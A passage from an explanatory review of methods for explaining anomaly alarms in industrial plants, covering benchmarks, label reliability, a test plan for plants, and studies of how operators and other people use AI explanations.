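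Recall and the temporal score can rank the same explanations differently. In attack 1, the VAE variant has a top-3 recall of 1 but a temporal score of 0.104, so the right valve entered the list late or stayed there only briefly. In attack 36, its recall is 0 and its temporal score is 0.716. The first explanation succeeds and the second fails if judged by recall alone, but an operator watching the live list would have found the second more useful.

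### A benchmark of 215 recordings

*Detect, Explain, Interpret*, published in October 2026, tests detection and explanation on the same data, then tests whether language models can describe the fault. Engineers at the cloud-storage company Scality produced the data by running a cluster of three storage servers under a constant workload for 18 hours at a time and recording 171 metrics every minute. Of the 215 recordings, 83 are normal. In the others, the engineers disconnected disks, blocked or slowed a server's network traffic, or killed storage processes. The faults lasted from one minute to more than nine hours. Because the engineers caused these faults in a running system, the other components reacted as they would in a real failure.

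The team compared 18 detection methods. The best were four neural networks trained on the normal recordings and KMeansAD, a much simpler clustering method that needs no separate training data. The differences among these five were not statistically significant. The networks were better at detecting faint faults, such as the loss of a single disk, while KMeansAD was better at detecting failures that disturbed the whole system.

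For explanation, the team ranked the 171 metrics by three detectors' own scores for each metric. The measure was NDCG, which is 1 when all the responsible metrics are at the top and gives less credit the further down they are:

| Fault | Labelled metrics (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
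| One server cut off | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Processes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Processes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Over all nine kinds of fault, the plain averages are 0.23 for the CNN, 0.20 for KMeansAD and 0.21 for OmniAnomaly, a recurrent network. The random ranking averages 0.24. Scores in the last row are higher because more than half of the metrics there count as correct, so a random list also does well.

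The labels make these results look somewhat worse than they are. They mark the metrics of the component that the engineers attacked, and 47 is the number of metrics recorded for one server (19 for the server and 4 for each of its 7 disks). When a process dies, the other servers take over its work, so their metrics change too, but a detector that ranks them highly gets no credit. The idle disks on the affected server count as correct even if nothing happened to them. The benchmark also tests only the detectors' built-in scores, not SHAP, LEMNA or conditional attribution. A storage cluster has no tanks or control valves, though it presents the same difficulty that healthy parts compensate for a failed one.

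In the third task, five language models (Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral) answered a questionnaire about each recording in a single call, using summary statistics, plots or a written description of the plots. Most reported an anomaly every time. They named an affected metric correctly in 1% to 2% of cases on average, and the best model, Grok, in about 5%. They correctly identified when the fault occurred in 2% to 7% of cases, depending on the kind of input. Telling them that an anomaly was present raised both figures by 7 to 8 percentage points. Also naming the affected components improved their timing by 14 points, which suggests that a correct attribution would help a language model and a wrong one could mislead it. The team did not test agents that can query the data or work in several steps.

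### How far the labels can be trusted

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that the vast majority of evaluations assume the labels are correct. Evaluating detection requires correct start and end times. Evaluating explanations also requires labels that name the right variables, and data sets differ on which variables those are. SWaT's attack log names the variable that the attackers manipulated, so in the forged-level attack a ranking with the pump first counts as a failure, although the pump was behaving abnormally. The same ranking counts as a success if the labels include every affected variable. A plant needs both a list of manipulated variables and a list of affected ones, because an operator can use a ranking that leads to the right section of the plant even if the first item is a symptom.

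The number of attacks is also small. The VAE variant fully succeeded on 17 of the 36 SWaT attacks, which would give a 95% interval of about 32% to 63% for its rate of full success if those attacks were a random sample of possible ones. Comparisons between methods are just as uncertain. The VAE variant's lead over the UMAP variant in top-3 recall comes from four attacks in which the UMAP variant found nothing. The UMAP variant did better on five other attacks, by smaller amounts.

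SWaT's attacks are mostly abrupt, since the attackers overwrote a signal with a false value, and large deviations are the easiest to trace. Gradual faults, such as a fouled filter or a drifting sensor, are common in ordinary plants, so accuracy there may be lower than on the benchmarks. The causal digital twin of Homaei and colleagues, for example, was less accurate on slow attacks.

Many papers rely on even fewer events. The worked example of Evangelatos and colleagues, the highest accuracy figure for the causal digital twin, and the district-heating diagnoses are each based on one to three chosen cases. A good result on a chosen case shows that a method can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

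### A minimum test for a plant

A plant can run the following test on stored data before operators rely on any ranking. The engineers should set the pass marks before they see the results, or they will be tempted to adjust the marks to fit.

1. Collect every past event whose cause a repair or inspection confirmed, including those the detector missed. For each event, write down the responsible variable and the variables that reacted, before anyone sees an explanation.
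2. Explain each event at the moment of the first alarm and again 25 to 50 seconds later, as operators would see it. Record whether the responsible variable was in the top five.
3. Score two simple rankings on the same events, a random one and one by distance from average. A method that does no better than the second is not worth its computing time.
4. Explain a hundred normal windows. If a sensor leads these lists too, its place at the top during an alarm means little.
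5. Run the replacement test with two replacement values, the average and readings from similar normal moments, and compare with random and bottom-ranked variables. If the two values give opposite verdicts, look at those alarms by hand.
6. Scramble the detector and repeat the explanations. Then explain ten alarms ten times each with the original detector.
7. Inject small and large faults into every variable in turn, including a reading frozen at its last value.

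Steps 4 to 7 need no labelled events, so any plant can do them. Steps 1 to 3 show how often the explanation is correct, and their precision depends on the number of events. For a method that succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error is:

| Labelled events | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 percentage points |
| 24 | ±20 |
| 43 | ±15 |
| 96 | ±10 |
| 384 | ±5 |

About 25 events are enough to show that a method with 60% top-5 recall beats a random list, which would reach 10% on a plant with 51 variables. Choosing between two methods whose recall differs by ten percentage points takes well over a hundred events. Even after ten successes in ten events, the true rate could be as low as 74%, and after twenty in twenty, 86%.

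These figures assume independent events. The 420 flagged seconds of a seven-minute fault count as one event, and twenty failures of the same pump are closer to one event than to twenty. Most plants will start with fewer than 25 confirmed faults, so they should add each new one to the list and recalculate the margin.

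## Showing explanations to operators

A correct ranking helps only if operators use it well. Some researchers have asked operators whether they liked an explanation, while others have measured how quickly and accurately people answered questions. These results can differ because people may like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions.

### The Boxberg dashboard

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power station at Boxberg, Germany. The team came mainly from ABB and LEAG, the company that runs the station. Four or five operators watch the unit around the clock. The team trained an autoencoder on normal data from a ten-year archive and designed a screen to explain its alarms:

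| Element | What the operator sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Anomaly scores over time for one section of the plant | Reconstruction error |
| Similar events | Past anomalies that resemble the selected one | Clusters of anomalies with similar errors per signal |
| Signal contributions | A ring chart with each signal's share of the anomaly | Each signal's errors, added up over the event |
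| Expected and actual trend | Two lines for any signal in the ring chart | The readings and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them |
| Related alarms | The number and text of ordinary alarms during the event | The control system's alarm log |
| Feedback | Buttons to confirm or reject the anomaly, and a field for notes | The operator |

In September 2023 the team presented the dashboard to operators at LEAG's training centre, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated each element of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave the highest rating to the ring chart of signal contributions, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look.

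Most operators also gave the expected trend the top mark. The existing screens don't show a signal's normal range, so operators have to look up its limits in the control system. The team had doubted that the alarm list would add anything, since every alarm already appears on other screens, but the operators said it would save them searching. They thought similar past events would help mainly when somebody had already found their cause. All of them wanted the software to raise alerts and leave every action to people.

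These ratings measure how helpful the dashboard looked. The operators did not use it to diagnose a fault, and the ratings do not show whether the chart identified the right signals. The chart ranks signals by error, so smearing affects it. Smearing also affects the expected trend. If the three gauges on the tank read 0, 3 and 3, the autoencoder might draw the expected line at 2 for all three. An operator who clicked on a working gauge would then see a convincing but wrong expected line, and the gauge would appear to read too high.

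### Long lists and missed causes

A list of sensors is only useful if the responsible one is usually on it, and Fung and colleagues asked practitioners how they weigh that against the list's length. They recruited seven people, most of them in security or engineering roles and not control-room operators. Each saw a sample ranking for a SWaT attack and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5 for lists of different lengths and miss rates. The miss rate, in brackets, is the share of attacks for which the manipulated variable is not on the list:

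| Variables shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 variables in the sample can't miss anything, and it scored 2.43. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer seeing 10 to 20 variables over seeing only the top few.

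The table also supports a different reading, because the longer lists had lower miss rates. At a miss rate of 10%, five variables scored 4.14 and twenty scored 3.14. At 20%, two variables and ten variables tied at 2.86. The longer list did better only at 5%, by 0.14, a difference that one person out of seven could make by changing a rating by one point. The practitioners apparently cared more about misses than about length. Reducing the misses of a five-variable list from 30% to 10% raised its rating by 1.57 points. Extending the list to twenty variables also reduced misses to 10%, but raised the rating by only 0.57.

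The high miss rates roughly match those of error ranking on SWaT with one of the neural networks, and the medium ones match those of the weighted ensemble. Practitioners who knew the miss rate therefore rated lists about as accurate as error ranking at most 2.14 out of 5. The Boxberg operators, who had no miss rate to go by, gave the same kind of ranking their highest mark. The two groups had different jobs and used different scales, so the comparison is loose. Still, a plant that asks its operators to rate an explanation should first tell them how often such explanations are wrong.

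The practitioners' comments fit this reading. Three complained that false alarms already cause too many needless investigations, and two doubted that operators would trust a model with a high error rate. One thought a list of up to ten sensors with few errors was often more useful than a shorter list with many errors.

### Past cases at a pulp mill

For the 2025 conference paper *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues began by interviewing and observing ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a key measurement drifts, the operators plot it with related variables and look through up to eight hours of past data for the cause. If that fails, they search weeks, months or even a year of records for a similar situation and check what worked then.

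The team built a prototype around this habit. It forecasts the Kappa value, which shows how much lignin remains in the pulp and should be about 30. When the forecast falls outside 27 to 32, the software finds the five most similar past cases in which the value stayed within that range. The operator can compare any signal in those cases with its current readings. A bar chart shows how much weight the forecasting model gives to each sensor.

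The authors call the past cases counterfactuals, although they are real records and not the smallest changes that would alter the model's output. Unlike a computed correction, a past case is always a state the plant has been in.

Five operators at one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Four said the past cases and the bar chart together best helped them understand the forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. Nearly all used the comparison panel heavily, and some relied mainly on it. They were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings, and they also wanted to see its date and any outside influences.

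The preference for the bar chart is weak evidence because some sensor names in the prototype were wrong and the team had told the operators to treat it as a mock-up. The software also explained a forecast rather than an alarm. The interest in past cases is more convincing because it matches what the team had seen operators do in the control room and what the Boxberg operators said about similar events.

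### Whether people diagnose faults better

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues tested 30 people who diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI agent. They randomly assigned each person to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The team counted correct diagnoses, measured how long diagnoses took, and used questionnaires to assess trust, mental workload, confidence and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on).

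Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher with explanations. The paper's summary does not list workload among the effects of explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust.

The performance result is encouraging because the task is closer to an operator's job than the tasks in most experiments on explanations. The trust result is more worrying. Explanations raised trust, but people who worked with a poor agent did not trust it significantly less than others trusted a good one. However, the experiment had only about ten people at each level of accuracy, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

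An older experiment tested a different kind of help on a more realistic process. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated distillation unit with 23 measured variables. In half of the tasks, the screen also predicted alarms an average of 28 seconds ahead, but gave no explanation. The students picked a cause from a list and scored 1 for the right one, 0.5 for a wrong one in the right section of the unit and 0 for anything else.

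| Measure | With early warnings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Average score | 0.648 | 0.701 |

The time saved is statistically significant, but the difference in scores is not. Adhitya and colleagues suggest that students reached the same conclusions sooner because the warnings gave them the same information earlier. More than 77% of the students found the warnings helpful.

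The warnings affected stronger and weaker students differently, which the average doesn't show. The 21 best students scored 0.94 with or without the warnings, while the 20 weakest scored 0.46 without them and 0.29 with them. With warnings, the weakest students made a larger share of their mouse clicks on relevant variables (89% compared with 78%) but clicked less often (3.8 times per task instead of 5.75). So the warnings directed them to the right signals, but they examined fewer of them and still drew the wrong conclusion. The team grouped the students by their results afterwards, so the finding needs confirming in another experiment. If it holds, a ranking of sensors could have the same effect on inexperienced operators, because it also directs attention without explaining what the readings mean.

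### When the software is wrong

People rely on software too much when they accept a wrong suggestion they could have rejected. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should stay alert to this tendency. Explanations are supposed to help by letting people see when the software is wrong.

They did so in a factory. In 2024, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had Siemens workers inspect 200 pictures of electronic products each and mark the defective ones. All of them saw the software's quality score, and half at random also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The team then ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on sound and defective items (or on X-rays with and without lesions):

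| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers and radiologists both did better with heatmaps and took no longer. The workers also caught more of the software's mistakes, but the radiologists caught fewer. This may be because the workers could always check the highlighted spot against a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, while radiologists have nothing so direct to compare with.

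The heatmap helped the radiologists overall because the software was usually right. It led to 9.7 more correct answers per hundred correct predictions and 6.9 fewer per hundred wrong ones. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if the software were right less than about 42% of the time. At the moment of detection, error ranking was right less often than that with all five detectors that Fung and colleagues tested. Nobody knows whether control-room operators would respond as the radiologists did, but the comparison suggests that an operator should never see only the top-ranked name.

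Other experiments have found less benefit. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people who were right 63% of the time alone worked with software that was right 75% of the time. Explanations of the software's individual predictions did not make their joint decisions more accurate or help people trust the software more when it was right than when it was wrong.

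Doctors also have trouble using explanations to spot a biased model. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it significantly, even though the doctors could see its explanations.

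People may hardly read the explanations they are shown. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues paid online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Each person gave an answer, saw the software's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The team had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it.

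People spent about half as long on the suggestion when the software agreed with them. Operators will therefore scrutinize a ranking least when it confirms their first hunch, even if both are wrong.

The form of the explanation affected whether participants changed their minds. Three groups saw the software's reasons as coloured cells in the data table, a bar chart or text, all with the same content, and a fourth group saw no reasons. When the software disagreed with a participant, the odds of a change of mind were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, though the margin of error runs from 2 to 22 times. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the software's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

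The participants' final answers were right 72.3% of the time, close to the roughly 73% they would have scored by copying the software. Operators know their plant far better than these participants knew the students, and they have more at stake. But they have little time for each alarm, so they too may skim an explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

If text persuades people whether or not it is right, its source matters. At Boxberg, the team added a text summary after the interviews, so the operators did not rate it. The software fills gaps in a template by fixed rules, such as describing an anomaly score as "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile. This method can't produce an invented cause, but its wording can exaggerate, because a quarter of the scores used to compute that percentile count as very high by definition.

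Language models write more freely, but they work with text, so the software must first convert the readings into a form they can process. *AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) does this for one signal at a time. The user marks the stretch to explain. The software expresses the readings in standard deviations from the signal's average, multiplies them by 100, rounds them and writes the marked stretch as a list. Values of 0.02, 0.05 and 3.01 standard deviations become "2, 5, 301". A short list can't show whether a jump is unusual for that signal, so a second network processes the entire recording and adds a numerical summary of each time step in the stretch to the language model's input.

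*Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that handles one signal at a time and divides the work of detecting and explaining anomalies among several language-model agents. Four agents look for different kinds of change: isolated spikes, lasting shifts, altered cycles and distorted shapes. They run statistical tools on the original readings, while the language model gets a compressed description. A fifth agent weighs their findings, scores the evidence for each anomaly from 0 to 100 and drops anomalies that score below 50. A sixth writes a report with an alarm level, the reasons for the alarm and suggested checks.

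Without its tools, SAGE's detection score (F1) on a web-traffic dataset fell from 79.69 to 34.79. SAGE was better at locating anomalies than at identifying their type. In a test with artificial anomalies, the agent responsible for distorted shapes located 97% of them, but SAGE's most confident label matched the true type in only 31% of the located cases.

Human raters preferred both systems to their competitors. For AXIS, experts scored answers to 140 questions, with two experts per question. They saw a plot of the signal and an expected answer written by a language model. Their main criterion was correctness, meaning how well the system's answer matched the expected one. Lan and colleagues filtered the expected answers against the known labels, but a high score still partly reflects agreement between two language models.

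Ten technically experienced people rated the output of SAGE and three other systems on 25 examples without knowing which system had produced it. SAGE averaged 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.07 for an earlier language-model system. Unlike operators, the raters could see where the true anomaly was.

A good rating of this kind doesn't show that the explanation names the right cause. The forged reading on SWaT showed the tank level jumping while the real level was falling. A system describing that signal might have written that the level jumped suddenly and that someone should check the tank for overfilling. A rater who saw only the signal would have had no reason to mark this down, since the description fits the curve and the advice sounds sensible. Kang and colleagues state that they had raters judge perceived quality and did not verify any causes. They also say that a single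 signal cannot reveal the external event behind a change.

In a plant with 51 variables, someone also has to choose which signal to describe. If an attribution method chooses, the text repeats its errors more convincingly. Letting the language model choose is no better, because such models rarely named an affected signal in the benchmark of storage-cluster faults. It is safer to describe the signals that the operator has selected, with the plotted readings beside the text and no statement about the cause.

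### What to put on the screen

A plant can use its own test results to decide how many variables to list. When the convolutional network of Fung and colleagues is used to rank variables by error, the manipulated variable comes first in 39 out of 100 detected events. It is in the top five in 57 and in the top ten in 68, so the second five variables add only 11 events. If each check takes a minute, an operator also has time to check five variables for one alarm. It makes sense to show five at first and let the operator open the rest.

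The software should group signals from the same machine before it shortens the list. Otherwise, five entries may all point to one pump, while a longer list may involve only three machines. It should also translate coded sensor names, as suggested in the Boxberg interviews, because younger staff can't be expected to read them at a glance.

Percentages need careful labels. Because a ring chart adds up to 100%, an operator could easily read a share of 49% as a 49% chance that the sensor is faulty. The figure is only that sensor's share of the anomaly score, and a healthy pump can get more than 90%, as happened in one SWaT attack. The screen should therefore label the figure "share of the anomaly score" and show the method's record next to it as counts, for example "the faulty variable ranked in the top five in 14 of 24 confirmed faults", so that operators can see how little evidence there is.

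The software can also show how stable the ranking is. If it explains six windows around the alarm, it can display "first in five of six windows" for a variable, which is more informative to an operator than a decimal number. If a different variable leads in each window, the display should state that there is no clear candidate and show only the trends.

Operators also need something to check the ranking against, as the factory workers had. For a tank level, this could be a second gauge or the level calculated from the inflow and outflow. The autoencoder's expected line is a poor substitute because it comes from the same model as the ranking. A similar past event also helps if its entry includes the cause that a repair confirmed.

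Operators can practise with the screen on a simulator before using it on a live plant. Some of the exercises should include a wrong ranking. The plant can then compare how often operators find the fault with a correct ranking, a wrong one and none. If they do much worse with a wrong ranking than with none, they are relying on the rankings too much.

### What to record for later review

Operators raised more concerns about the feedback buttons than about anything else on the Boxberg dashboard. They worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject every anomaly, and that retraining on this feedback would teach the model to ignore real ones. They also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes about the same event, and someone would then have to work out which note was right.

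Both problems are smaller if the software keeps an operator's opinion separate from the confirmed cause. For each alarm, it could store:

- the readings around the alarm, with the versions of the detector and the explanation method
- the ranking as the operator saw it, and when it appeared
- the operator's first suspicion
- what staff checked, in which order, and what they found
- the cause, once a repair or a second measurement has confirmed it, and who confirmed it

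Only the last entry should affect retraining or be used to judge the ranking. A rejected alarm should stay in the records as unexplained until someone finds a reason for it. Conflicting notes can stay side by side, with the confirmed one marked.

Operators can record their first suspicion in a few seconds before the ranking appears, and comparing it with their final diagnosis shows what the ranking changed. Suppose the first suspicion was right in 12 of 30 events and the final diagnosis in 16. The net gain of four could come from operators correcting seven wrong suspicions and abandoning three right ones after seeing the ranking. Those three events would be worth reviewing.

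Asking operators for their first suspicion may also influence them. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken longer over their own answer were less likely to change it, which preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. A plant could therefore ask for a first suspicion in simulator exercises and in a sample of live alarms, but not during an alarm flood, when operators have no time to spare.
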